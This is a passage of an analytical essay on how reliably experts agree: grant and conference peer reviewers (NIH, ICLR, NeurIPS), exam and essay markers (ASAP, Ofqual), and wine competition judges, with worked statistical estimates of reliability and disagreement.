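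This demonstration exaggerates the effect of selection because Erosheva and colleagues ranked the applications by the same scores they then used to estimate reliability. Applications can reach the top of such a ranking through lucky scores as well as high quality, and dropping the rest removes much of the variation between average scores. If quality and reviewer error are both normally distributed, keeping the top half by these scores produces a reliability estimate of zero, although new reviewers scoring the same applications would still have a reliability of about 0.24.

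Pier and colleagues did use new reviewers, so the effect on their result should be smaller. Erosheva and colleagues place the 25 applications in roughly the top 18 per cent. Starting from a reliability of 0.34, the same model predicts a reliability of about 0.10 if the NIH had funded exactly the best 18 per cent, and about 0.21 if it had funded the applications with the best average scores from three reviewers. Pier's 95 per cent confidence interval is 0 to 0.14. Selection could explain the whole result if NIH panels choose very accurately, but otherwise explains only part of it.

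A larger experiment with a wider range of applications also found low reliability. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analysed reviews by 412 scientists of 48 NIH applications. The NIH had funded half of these at the first attempt and the other half only after revision. Reviewers saw the original, unsuccessful versions of the second group. Each reviewer read three applications, so every application had about 26 reviews, compared with three or four in Pier's study. They estimated a reliability of 0.2 for the average score of three reviewers, which implies about 0.08 for a single reviewer. They calculated that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

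Range restriction is a weaker explanation here, although the sample still left out applications that never won funding. The setting may also have mattered, since the reviewers were taking part in a study and the researchers had replaced applicants' names with invented ones, so reviewers could not rely on reputation. They agreed most when rating the investigator, perhaps because they could count past grants and publications. The result is good evidence that reviewers struggle to rank fundable applications, but weaker evidence about how well the NIH separates them from poor ones.

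Pairs of reviewers also agree more often about weak applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs agreed on whether an application deserved a fundable score for 81 to 82 per cent of poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because reviewers often agree by chance when few applications receive fundable scores.

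### Other funders

The largest recent study found slightly lower reliability than at NeurIPS. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Applications averaged 3.5 to 4.7 reviews, which raised the reliability of their average scores to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

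Erosheva and colleagues also list earlier estimates from the Austrian Science Fund and the Australian Research Council. The Australian figures are low partly because the council had already removed the weakest 22 per cent of proposals.

| Reviews | Number of items | Reliability of one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Journals, 48 studies | 19,443 | 0.34 |
| NeurIPS, 2014 and 2021 | 166 and 882 | 0.26–0.32 |
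| NSF, 1981 | 150 | 0.28–0.37 |
| NIH, full range | 2,076 | 0.34 |
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72 | 0.37 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 |
| Australian Research Council, top 78% | 2,331 | 0.15–0.17 |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 |
| NIH, all eventually funded | 48 | 0.08 |
| NIH, all funded | 25 | 0 |

Reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie Actions, which fund researchers' training and mobility, seem to agree unusually well, but that may not mean their scores are reliable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement, even before reviewers discussed the proposals. Hesselberg and colleagues include it among studies that measure how many points reviewers' scores lie from their average for the proposal. At the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers were on average only 0.54 points from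 the mean on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap of the four funders. Dam also had the lowest reliability, because its applications received similar scores. The Marie Curie proposals generally scored highly, so the same may be true of them.

### Estimating disagreement from public scores

Sending papers to two committees requires many extra reviews, and only NeurIPS has done it at this scale for machine-learning papers. Huang tried to estimate the same disagreement between committees using the scores and decisions that ICLR publishes. The data cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025.

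Huang began by splitting the variation in scores into paper quality and reviewer noise. In the model, each paper has a hidden quality, and each reviewer's impression equals that quality plus random noise with a variance of 1. A set of cut-points, estimated separately for each year, converts impressions into the scores on the review form. This allows for the fact that ICLR has used ten-point, four-point and six-point scales. If quality has a variance of σ², its share of the variation is

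ρ = σ² / (σ² + 1)

The estimated quality share was highest in 2017, at 0.58, and lowest in 2021, at 0.38. "Quality" here means shared quality. The data do not identify reviewers, so differences in leniency count as noise.

The next step was to model the decision. Huang used the accepted and rejected papers to estimate how the chance of acceptance depends on the mean and standard deviation of a paper's scores:

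probability of acceptance = logistic(α + 3.37 × mean − 0.14 × standard deviation)

The logistic function converts any number into a probability, and α differs from year to year. A half-point rise in mean score would raise a paper's chance of acceptance from 50 to 84 per cent. Disagreement between reviewers slightly lowers a paper's chance of acceptance.

Huang then simulated two committees for every paper. The simulation draws a plausible value for the paper's quality and generates an independent set of scores for each committee. A committee accepts the paper if the formula gives its scores at least a one-half probability of acceptance. Huang ran the simulation 1,000 times and counted how often the two decisions differed. With ICLR's usual number of reviewers, three until 2020 and four afterwards, the committees disagreed on about 20 to 25 per cent of papers, depending on the year.

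This is about half as often as random committees would disagree at ICLR's acceptance rates. The real NeurIPS committees of 2021 disagreed only about a third less often than random ones would. Either ICLR reviews its papers more consistently than NeurIPS, or the model overestimates consistency.

To check the model, Huang applied the 2021 version to the NeurIPS acceptance rate of 26.2 per cent.

| | Disagreement rate | 95% interval |
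|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, papers not withdrawn | 26.6% | 23.6–29.8% |
| Model, three reviewers | 24.0% | 22.5–25.6% |
| Model, four reviewers | 21.9% | 20.3–23.4% |

The difference could be chance with three reviewers (*p* = 0.15) but probably is not with four (*p* = 0.008), which seems to have been the usual number at NeurIPS that year. Passing the check with three reviewers is also weak support for the model, because the check can hardly detect one that overstates reviewer noise. When Huang set the quality share to 0.2, far below the estimate, the disagreement rate with four reviewers was 25.6 per cent, which would also have passed. A share of 0.7 gave 11.5 per cent and clearly failed.

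One possible cause of the failure is that the simulated chairs follow a fixed rule. When Huang let them accept each paper at random with the probability given by the formula, disagreement rose to 25.7 per cent with four reviewers per paper, within the NeurIPS interval. But randomness in the chairs' decisions cannot explain why the model also overestimates the correlation between committees' average scores. Discussion among reviewers or a wider spread of paper quality at ICLR could explain that. The estimate of 20 to 25 per cent is probably an underestimate.

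### Has disagreement increased?

ICLR received 489 submissions in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025, and many researchers suspect that this growth has made reviewing worse. If every simulated committee has two reviewers, disagreement rises from 23.0 to 30.3 per cent, or by 0.62 percentage points a year (*p* = 0.017). With the number of reviewers ICLR actually used, the rise is only 0.25 points a year and could easily be due to chance. ICLR's move from three reviewers to four in 2021 offset much of the increase.

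Withdrawals make even the clearer trend hard to interpret. Authors mostly withdraw papers with low scores, so leaving these papers out raises the disagreement rate, as it did for NeurIPS in 2021. Withdrawn papers made up 0 per cent of the 2017 data and 25.3 per cent of the 2025 data. When Huang included the withdrawn papers, the increase with two reviewers fell by about two-thirds, to 0.21 points a year (*p* = 0.39). The increase disappeared without the 2017 data, which may be missing withdrawn papers.

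Removing the withdrawn papers' scores from the model altogether creates a different problem, because it can make reviewers seem to have become noisier when they haven't. Huang showed this with artificial data in which the quality share stayed at 0.45 for nine years while a growing number of the lowest-scoring papers dropped out. The estimated share fell steadily because the remaining papers were more alike. In the real data, with withdrawn papers' scores included, the quality share shows no significant trend. But nine yearly values are too few to detect any but a fairly steep trend, and changes to the scoring scale may also have affected the estimates.

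The other evidence does not point to a decline in consistency either. The two NeurIPS experiments found almost the same disagreement rate seven years apart, despite a fivefold increase in submissions. At the Norwegian funders, the average distance between a reviewer's score and the mean for the application fell by about 12 per cent over ten years. Reviewers may have become more consistent, or scores may only have become more bunched.

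### Scores in different research areas

Even when reviewers agree on a paper's score, that score can lead to different decisions in different research topics. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic. Among papers with an average score of about 5, ICLR accepted 52.6 per cent in the five most successful topics and 6.6 per cent in the five least successful.

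That ratio greatly overstates the typical difference, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. It compares the two most extreme of 55 topics, and each of those two has only about 70 to 85 papers. It also combines six years of data, and the score needed for acceptance fell in the later years, which favours topics that grew recently. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at a score of about 5 was 6.2 percentage points, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 15.3 points.

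Chance may account for much of this too. If every topic had 50 papers at that score and the same true acceptance rate of 30 per cent, chance alone would produce a median gap of about 6 points and a 90th-to-10th-percentile gap of about 17. With 100 papers per topic, the gaps would be about 4 and 12 points.

A joint test of all the topics gives better evidence. Xu and colleagues predicted each paper's decision from its score and year, then added its topics. In their strictest version, the improvement measured 180 on a scale where irrelevant topics would average 146 (*p* = 0.028). Topic therefore seems to have a modest effect on the decision at a given score. The data do not show whether some communities score more harshly or whether area chairs correctly use information that the scores leave out.

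Sending a paper to a second committee would not reveal a difference in leniency between fields. Both committees would normally come from the paper's own field, so if reviewers there are harsh, both will score it low, and their shared harshness would be counted as agreement about the paper.

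## How closely do two markers of the same essay agree?

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott, of the University of Wisconsin, sent copies of the same two English examination papers to high schools and asked teachers to mark them out of 100. The 142 teachers who replied gave one paper marks from 64 to 98 and the other from 50 to the high nineties. According to *What We Know About Grading*, they also disagreed about which paper was better.

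These ranges exaggerate the usual disagreement, because a range depends on the two most extreme markers and grows with the number of markers. If marks follow a normal distribution, 142 of them should span about 5.3 standard deviations. The standard deviation would then be about 6 points for the first paper and 9 for the second, and two teachers picked at random would typically differ by 7 to 10 points.

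Starch and Elliott repeated the exercise in 1913 with a mathematics paper and a history paper and found even more disagreement about both. The mathematics teachers disagreed about a single answer roughly as much as about the whole paper. Starch and Elliott concluded that the subject mattered less than "the examiner and method of examination."

The teachers in the 1912 study had no common marking scheme. Brimi (2011), in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, repeated that study with ninety high school teachers from one district, who had all trained in the same method of assessing writing. The 73 who returned a mark scored the essay between 50 and 96, about as wide a spread as in 1912.

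Studies of one or two essays show how far marks can differ, but not how well markers tell better essays from worse ones. Measuring that requires two people to mark the same large set of essays.

### Trained markers with a rubric

Large testing programmes give their markers a rubric, a written description of what an essay needs for each grade. The best-known collection of essays marked this way comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 competition for essay-grading software. The collection has eight sets of essays, one set per prompt, and two trained people marked every essay.

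*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reproduces the instructions for the first set, in which 13- and 14-year-olds had 45 minutes to draft a persuasive essay. Markers read each essay once and grade their overall impression from 1 to 6. The rubric describes each grade, but no description fits every essay. A committee of experienced readers therefore also chooses several real essays for each grade, called "anchor papers," to show how much essays with the same grade can vary. Markers also learn to grade an unfinished essay on the part the student completed.

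Uto calculated the agreement between the two markers in each ASAP set. QWK averaged 0.754 and ranged from 0.629 to 0.851. It averaged 0.79 for the four prompts that asked for a short response to a text and 0.72 for the four that asked for a longer composition. The set with the longest essays had the lowest agreement. A likely reason, given by Williamson (2026) in *Principles of AI use in marking*, is that tasks allowing more freedom produce more varied responses, which are harder to mark consistently.

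The newer PERSUADE collection contains 25,996 argumentative essays on 15 topics by American students in grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18. According to *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), trained markers graded them from 1 to 6. *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) reports a QWK of 0.745 for ASAP 2.0, a dataset that extends PERSUADE. This is almost the same as the average for the original ASAP sets.

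Markers agree less about particular aspects of an essay. In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by people learning English, a pool of 26 trained markers graded six aspects separately. Uto's figures for their agreement range from 0.469 for vocabulary to 0.522 for grammar. Markers of the PERSUADE essays also judged how effective each part of the argument was, such as a claim or counterclaim. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) reports a kappa of only 0.316 for these judgments and leaves them out of its analysis for that reason.

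Markers who grade a whole essay agree much more than reviewers of research papers, whose single-reviewer reliability is usually between 0.2 and 0.35. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of two ASAP markers has a reliability of 0.86. A conference whose reviewers had a reliability of 0.3 would need about 14 reviewers per paper to reach the same reliability.

### Three measures of the same grades

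*Language models and Automated Essay Scoring* (2019) names exact agreement and QWK as the main measures of agreement between markers. Exam boards also report how often two marks are within one grade of each other. These three measures can give very different impressions of the same marking. The table below shows invented grades, from 1 to 6, that two markers gave the same 100 essays.

| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | B gives 4 | B gives 5 | B gives 6 |
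|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives 3 | 0 | 4 | 17 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| A gives 4 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| A gives 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| A gives 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The markers give the same grade to 56 of the 100 essays (the diagonal), so exact agreement is 56 per cent. They differ by one grade on 40 essays and by two grades on the other 4, so they are within one grade on 96 per cent. The average squared gap is (40 × 1 + 4 × 4)/100, or 0.56. Pairing the grades at random would give 2.9, so QWK is 1 − 0.56/2.9, or 0.81.

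Agreement within one grade is the easiest to achieve, though it sounds the most impressive. If both markers kept their totals for each grade but assigned the grades to essays at random, they would still be within one grade on 62 per cent of the essays and agree exactly on 23 per cent. Ordinary Cohen's kappa, which gives no credit for near misses, is (0.56 − 0.23)/(1 − 0.23), or 0.43, compared with a QWK of 0.81 for the same grades. If the PERSUADE figure of 0.316 is an ordinary kappa, as it appears to be, much of the gap between it and 0.745 may come from the choice of measure.

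QWK also depends on how much the essays vary. Among the 60 essays that marker A graded 3 or 4, exact agreement is 57 per cent and agreement within one grade is 97 per cent, both slightly higher than in the full set. But QWK falls to 0.36 because the grades cover a narrower range.

Exact agreement has been measured in more operational examinations than QWK has. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018) collects results from several countries. In the Test of Written English, which applicants to American universities used to take, markers gave 65 to 75 per cent of essays the definitive grade. Another study of essays on a six-level scale found exact agreement of 59 to 63 per cent. Across studies of six-mark questions, exact agreement ranged from 46 to 75 per cent and agreement within one mark from 87 to 98 per cent. Converting any of these figures into a QWK requires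 knowing how the grades were spread.

### The "definitive" grade

Rhead and colleagues wrote their report for Ofqual, which regulates exams in England. It covers GCSEs, which students usually take at 16, and AS and A levels, which they take at 17 and 18. Exam boards check their markers with "seeds." Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) explains that senior examiners choose some students' answers before marking starts and agree what mark each should get. The board mixes these answers into the ordinary marking without telling the examiner. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) puts seeds at about 5 per cent of what an examiner marks. A board may pause and retrain an examiner whose marks are too far from the agreed ones.

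The senior examiners' mark is called the definitive mark, and the student whose answer became the seed receives it. Rhead and colleagues acknowledge that it can be wrong, particularly when most examiners give the answer a different mark. Boards keep no formal record of who set each definitive mark.

Rhead and colleagues used 16.4 million marks from summer 2017 to calculate how often a student would receive the grade that the definitive marks would have produced. The calculation has four steps:

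1. For each question, subtract the definitive mark from each examiner's mark, and find the mean and variance of the differences.
2. Add up the means and the variances for all the questions on the paper. The square root of the total variance is the standard deviation for the whole paper.
3. For each possible definitive total, use a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation to find the probability that the examiners' total falls in the same grade.
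4. Average these probabilities, giving more weight to totals that more students received.

Suppose each grade covers 10 marks, and the differences between examiners' totals and the definitive totals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. A student whose definitive total is in the middle of a grade has a 68 per cent chance of receiving that grade. For a student one mark above a boundary, the chance is 54 per cent. If students are spread evenly over the grade, the average chance is 61 per cent. Halving the standard deviation would raise it to 80 per cent, and so would doubling the width of the grades with the same marking. The measure therefore depends on the design of the examination as well as the consistency of its markers.

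| Subject | Average probability of the definitive grade, single papers |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.88 |
| Chemistry | 0.86 |
| Physics | 0.81 |
| French | 0.74 |
| Psychology | 0.64 |
| Geography | 0.60 |
| English language | 0.52 |
| History | 0.51 |
| English literature | 0.51 |
| English language and literature | 0.45 |

Students take two or more papers for most qualifications, and errors on different papers partly cancel out. If the example above had three such papers, the grades would be three times as wide but the standard deviation would be only √3 times as large, raising the probability from 61 to 77 per cent. For whole qualifications, Rhead and colleagues found that the probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.52 for an English language and literature qualification to 0.96 for a mathematics qualification. The probability of being within one grade of it was above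 0.95 for every qualification.

Under the simple model in the example, a probability of 0.52 means that the standard deviation of marking differences is nearly two-thirds of the width of a grade, while 0.96 means it is about a twentieth. Mathematics papers consist mainly of short questions with a right answer, whereas two examiners can reasonably disagree about an essay. But in 1913, when teachers marked without a common scheme, they disagreed more about mathematics than about English. Mathematics evidently does not guarantee agreement unless the marks are tied to specific steps and answers.

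Marking experience may matter less than expected. *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010) compared examiners, trainee teachers and undergraduates marking GCSE English. The three groups were equally accurate on average. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but no more consistent than the trainee teachers.

### Is a different grade a wrong grade?

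The results attracted attention as soon as Ofqual published the first version in 2016. Dickens's *Half of English Literature exam papers not given 'correct' grade, Ofqual finds* reported that nearly half of students did not get the "correct" grade on one English literature paper. The 2018 update led the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) to make a broader claim in the title of *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*

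About 99 per cent of the research data came from seeds, which some boards distribute as whole papers and others as single questions or small groups of questions. Nobody compared two grades for the same student, although HEPI says the researchers did this for a very large number of exams that two people had marked blind. The probabilities are calculated, and they depend on the calculation's assumptions.

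Adding the variances of the questions assumes that an examiner's errors on different questions are unrelated, which probably makes marking look more consistent than it is. Where one examiner marks a whole paper, a severe examiner is likely to be severe on many of the questions, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. Examiners may also recognise a seed they have marked before.

However, the boards record only one definitive mark per answer, even when an essay may deserve any of several. Rhead and colleagues point out that the probabilities would be somewhat higher if every legitimate mark counted. So it is misleading, at least in essay subjects, to call any grade other than the definitive one wrong.

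The probabilities also describe how often an examiner agrees with a senior examiner, not with another ordinary one. In the example with a 61 per cent probability, two ordinary examiners would give the same grade only about 49 per cent of the time, assuming that their errors were independent and the definitive mark contained no error.

The distinction matters most at the boundary between grades 3 and 4 in GCSE English, because students who get a 3 usually have to keep studying for the exam and resit it. FE Week's *GCSE re-sits wrong grades drain students and resources* estimates that about 23,405 of the 120,026 candidates who received a 3 should have had a 4. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* gives a higher number. The FE Week estimate assumes that the average probability of receiving the definitive grade, 61 per cent, applies at grade 3 and that errors are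 equally common in both directions. On those assumptions, about as many students would have received a 4 when their definitive grade was a 3, so re-marking every paper would not greatly change the number who resit.

### More recent evidence

Ofqual's published measurements still come from examinations held in 2017 or earlier. Rhead and colleagues found little change in exact agreement on six-mark questions between 2013 and 2017. On EdCentral, an education research site, the campaigner Dennis Sherwood calls for Ofqual to publish the figures routinely.

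The newer statistics come from reviews of marking, which schools can request when they doubt a result. Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?* reports that reviewers found an error in 38.8 per cent (198,880) of the 513,045 papers and other components they reviewed from summer 2025. This is a poor estimate of the error rate for all papers, because schools mostly ask about results that look too low or fall just below a boundary. A review is also not an independent second marking. According to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), the board changes the mark if the review finds that an error made it incorrect. Many errors are too small to affect the grade. EdCentral reports that, for 2024, about 330,000 grades were challenged and almost 75,000 of them (23 per cent) were changed.

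The government plans to shorten GCSE examinations by two and a half to three hours for a typical student taking eight or nine subjects. Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, told the House of Commons Education Committee in January 2026 that this was possible without jeopardising the reliability of grades. Shorter examinations have fewer questions over which errors can cancel out, but a modest cut should have a small effect. In the earlier example, making the paper a tenth shorter would lower the probability of receiving the definitive grade from 61 to 59 per cent.

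### The same student on a different topic

Even if markers agreed perfectly, the grade on one essay would not reliably measure how well a student writes, because the student may know more about one topic than another or write better on some days than others. Researchers can separate this variation from disagreement between markers only if each student writes several essays.

In *The Measurement of Writing Ability* (1966), Fred Godshalk, Frances Swineford and William Coffman had 646 high school students write on five topics. Five readers graded each essay on a three-point scale from a quick overall impression. The total of a student's 25 grades had a reliability of 0.921 if only the readers changed, and 0.841 if both the readers and the topics changed.

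These two figures are enough to divide the variation in grades into three parts. If the variance of the average of the 25 grades is set to 1, the student's general writing ability accounts for 0.841. Differences in how well the student wrote on the five topics account for 0.921 − 0.841, or 0.080, and disagreement between readers accounts for the remaining 0.079. Averaging divided the topic part by 5 and the reader part by 25, so for a single grade the three parts are 0.841, 0.40 and 1.98, or 26, 12 and 61 per cent of the total. The reliability of any other combination of essays and readers can be calculated from these parts.

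| Essays per student | Readers per essay | Reliability with new topics and readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.51 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.84 |

Five readings are more reliable when each is of a different essay (0.64) than when all five are of the same essay (0.51). Adding readers cannot raise the reliability of a single essay above 0.68. *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models* (2007) cites a 1971 study by Lucas in which going from one marker to two brought the greatest improvement.

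Modern rubrics reduce the share of the variation in grades that comes from markers, but students still write better on some topics than on others. In the 1966 data, these topic differences made up about a third of the variation that markers agreed on. If the same were true of ASAP, where two markers of one essay agree at 0.754, two single grades for different essays by the same student would correlate at only about 0.51.

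### Do markers repeat their own marks?

Older studies suggest that teachers without a rubric often disagree with their own earlier marks. In 1925 C. E. Hulten had 30 English teachers mark the same compositions twice, two months apart, and about a fifth of the marks changed from a pass to a fail or the reverse. Walter Eells reported in 1930 on 61 teachers who marked answers to history and geography questions twice, 11 weeks apart. Their self-consistency ranged from 0.25 to 0.51, depending on the question.

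The ASAP data contain no repeated marks by the same person, but they still set a lower limit on self-consistency. In the model from the first section, whatever two markers' judgments have in common is also common to each marker's repeated judgments, so self-consistency cannot be lower than consensus. The ASAP markers' average agreement of 0.754 implies that a typical marker's two blind marks would correlate at about 0.75 or more, and that leniency, personal taste and occasion noise together account for only about a quarter of the variation in their grades. Exam boards could find out how much each of the three contributes by giving examiners the same unfamiliar answers twice, several weeks apart.

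### The rubric or the range of ability?

Essay markers may agree more than peer reviewers because they have a rubric and anchor papers, or because school essays vary more in quality than research papers. A state's 13-year-olds include fluent writers and some who can barely finish a paragraph, and almost any reader could tell the two apart. Researchers who submit papers to a conference have already passed through years of selection.

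If the ASAP markers had scored only the best half of the essays, their agreement would have fallen from 0.75 to 0.53, assuming that essay quality is normally distributed and markers are equally noisy at every level. It would have been 0.43 for the best quarter and 0.40 for the middle 60 per cent. If conference submissions are about as selected as the best quarter of school essays, their narrower range of quality explains around 70 per cent of the difference between essay markers and reviewers with a reliability of 0.3. That comparison is only a guess, since nobody has measured the quality of papers and essays on a common scale.

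A wider range of ability is a less convincing explanation for the improvement since 1966. The figures from Godshalk and colleagues imply that two readers of the same essay agreed at only 0.39, though the writers were ordinary high school students. Those readers graded on a three-point scale, but a six-point scale would probably have raised agreement only to about 0.5. For range to explain the rest of the improvement, the ASAP essays would have to vary in quality about 1.8 times as much as the 1966 essays, relative to the markers' noise. A difference that large seems unlikely, because the ASAP students in each set were all in the same school year. Rubrics, anchor papers and training probably account for much of the rise from 0.5 to 0.75, while the range of ability better explains the gap between essays and research papers.

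## Can wine judges repeat their own scores, and do competitions agree?

Researchers have measured self-consistency more thoroughly in wine judging than in peer review or essay marking, because a judge can taste the same wine several times in an hour without knowing it, while a reviewer would recognise a repeated paper. On average, a judge's two scores for the same wine correlate at about 0.50. Results from different competitions agree much less, with an average correlation of 0.11 in the one large comparison.

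### Three glasses from one bottle

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested the judges at the California State Fair every year from 2005 to 2008. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each panel received a flight (a set of wines served together) of about 30 glasses. Four of the wines appeared three times each, and all three glasses of a wine came from the same bottle, so differences between bottles cannot explain why a judge's score changed. Pressure from colleagues cannot explain it either, because Hodgson analysed the scores that judges gave before any discussion.

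An invented example of what such a test can reveal uses the medal thresholds of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV). *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) gives these as 80 for Bronze, 85 for Silver and 90 for Gold.

| Wine | First glass | Second glass | Third glass | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 88 | 84 | Gold, Silver, Bronze |
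| B | 86 | 88 | 87 | Silver, Silver, Silver |
| C | 85 | 83 | 87 | Silver, Bronze, Silver |
| D | 74 | 74 | 74 | None |

This judge would give wine A any of the three medals, depending on the glass. Yet the intraclass correlation between the judge's repeated scores is 0.90, which looks excellent but comes almost entirely from wine D, which the judge consistently dislikes. Without wine D, the correlation is 0, because the judge's scores for A, B and C vary as much between glasses of the same wine as between different wines.

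At the State Fair, about 10 per cent of the judges kept their repeat scores for each of the four wines within a single medal band. Another 10 per cent gave at least one wine scores ranging from Bronze to Gold or wider. The rest fell in between.

Luck could have put many of these judges in one group or the other. If every judge had the same 56 per cent chance of keeping a wine's scores within one band, about 10 per cent would do so for all four wines (0.56⁴ = 0.10). If every judge also had a 2.6 per cent chance of ranging from Bronze to Gold on any one wine, about 10 per cent would do so at least once. Judges probably differ in skill, but four wines are too few to show which judges are skilled.

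Judges repeated a score exactly about 18 per cent of the time, mostly for wines they rejected. This may be because some wines have obvious faults. Bodington has suggested that even an unskilled judge could pick out a glass of vinegar. The scale may also contribute, since two quite different low opinions will produce the same number if judges score every wine they reject at or near the bottom. The judges were least consistent about the wines competing for medals, just as reviewers at the National Institutes of Health agreed least about the strongest applications.

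### Other tests of self-consistency

A larger Australian study had more favorable results. Gawel and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, collected scores over 15 years from 571 people on an advanced wine assessment course, three-quarters of them winemakers. The tasters scored wines out of 20 for overall quality. They knew the course was testing their consistency, but not which wines in each flight were duplicates.

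Gawel and Godden calculated the correlation between a taster's two scores, the absolute difference between them, and how often both fell in the same quality category. They used three measures because a taster can do well on one and badly on another.

Two-thirds of the tasters had a statistically significant correlation between their first and second scores for red wines, and half did for white wines. For most tasters, the absolute difference between the two scores was small, and agreement on the category ranged from moderate to very high. Most also distinguished clearly between wines, so their consistency did not come simply from giving every wine a similar score. Their performance did not change systematically over the 15 years.

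A significant correlation is a low standard, because it only shows that a taster did better than chance. A taster without one may still be somewhat consistent, but there were too few duplicates to detect it. Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters scored reds more consistently because they used depth of colour to judge quality. If so, a taster who relied on colour would repeat their scores even if their palate were unreliable.

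Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, applied a stricter test to both sets of data, proposing that an expert judge should reach a weighted kappa of 0.7 between their own repeated scores. Fewer than 30 per cent of the judges in either study met this standard. The trained markers in the ASAP essay collection reached an average QWK (a version of weighted kappa) of 0.754 with each other, although school essays may differ more in quality than wines in a competition.

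*Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) gathered the available studies and compared them with research on six other professions, including medicine, clinical psychology and auditing. Wine judges had an average self-consistency of 0.50 and an average consensus of 0.34. In the other professions, the averages ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 for self-consistency and from 0.37 to 0.75 for consensus.

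Wine judges trail other professions by much more in self-consistency than in agreement with one another. They agree with one another only slightly less than members of the least consistent of the other professions, and about as well as journal reviewers, whose average intraclass correlation was also 0.34. But half of the variation in an average wine judge's scores would not reappear if the same judge tasted the wines again. Comparisons between professions are rough, because a doctor who sees both healthy and very ill patients has an easier task than a judge with 30 competently made Chardonnays.

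### Did the wine decide the award?

Hodgson also used an analysis of variance to test whether the State Fair panels had responded to the wine at all. This analysis divided the variation in a panel's scores among the wine, the judge, and the interaction between them, which appears when judges prefer different wines. Each factor is significant if it produces more variation than a judge's own inconsistency could easily explain.

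The wine was the only significant factor in 30 of the 65 panels, so Hodgson concluded that only about half of the panels "presented awards based solely on wine quality." A panel fails this test if one judge is more severe than the others or prefers a different style, even when all four judges respond strongly to quality.

A panel can also fail by chance. Suppose every panel matched Ashton's averages, with a consensus of 0.34 and a self-consistency of 0.50, all judges were equally lenient, and the four wines were a random sample of the entries. Shared quality would influence the scores of every panel, but the wine factor would be significant in only about five panels out of six, because in some panels the four wines would happen to be of similar quality. Differences in taste would often make one of the other factors significant too.

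On these assumptions, the wine would be the only significant factor in about 40 per cent of panels, or 26 of the 65. Hodgson found 30, which is slightly more. The difference would be wider if leniency added a tenth to the variance of the scores, because the expected share would then fall to about 22 per cent. His result is therefore what we would expect from panels of ordinary reliability, and it gives no reason to think that half of them ignored quality.

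### Scores as random draws

The analyst Jeff Bodington has spent more than a decade developing models that treat a wine score as one draw from a range of scores the judge might have given. *Disentangling Wine Judges' Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference* (Bodington, 2017) used blind repeat tastings to fit a model with three components, roughly corresponding to shared quality, personal taste and occasion noise. The model fitted significantly better than chance (*p* < 0.001). According to the model, awards based on each wine's expected score, rather than on a single tasting, would go to different wines.

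Bodington's 2023 review adds that the amount of noise varies. One judge may be more erratic than another, and the same judge may be surer about some wines than others. The simple model in the first section uses the same noise variance for every judge and wine, so its figures are averages that may not fit any particular judge well.

In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) analysed the scores that 54 judges gave to 2,811 wines at the 2019 State Fair, and measured how well each judge's scores could be predicted from those of the others. Most judges' scores had a strong positive correlation with their colleagues' scores, but about 10 per cent of judges gave scores that were indistinguishable from random ones.

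Too little data is unlikely to explain this. With four judges to a panel, each would have scored about 200 wines, enough to make a multiple correlation above about 0.2 statistically significant. But although Bodington describes the test as one of consistency, it measures consensus, so a judge with unusual tastes who gave each wine the same score every time could also appear random.

Competitions usually add up or average the judges' scores, but Bodington (2025) argues in *Wine Stars & Bars* that a total is a poor guide to which wine the judges preferred. If three judges each score a wine from 1 to 5, their scores can add up to 9 in 19 ways. The judges agree completely if all three give the wine a 3, but they disagree strongly if one gives it a 1, another a 3 and the last a 5.

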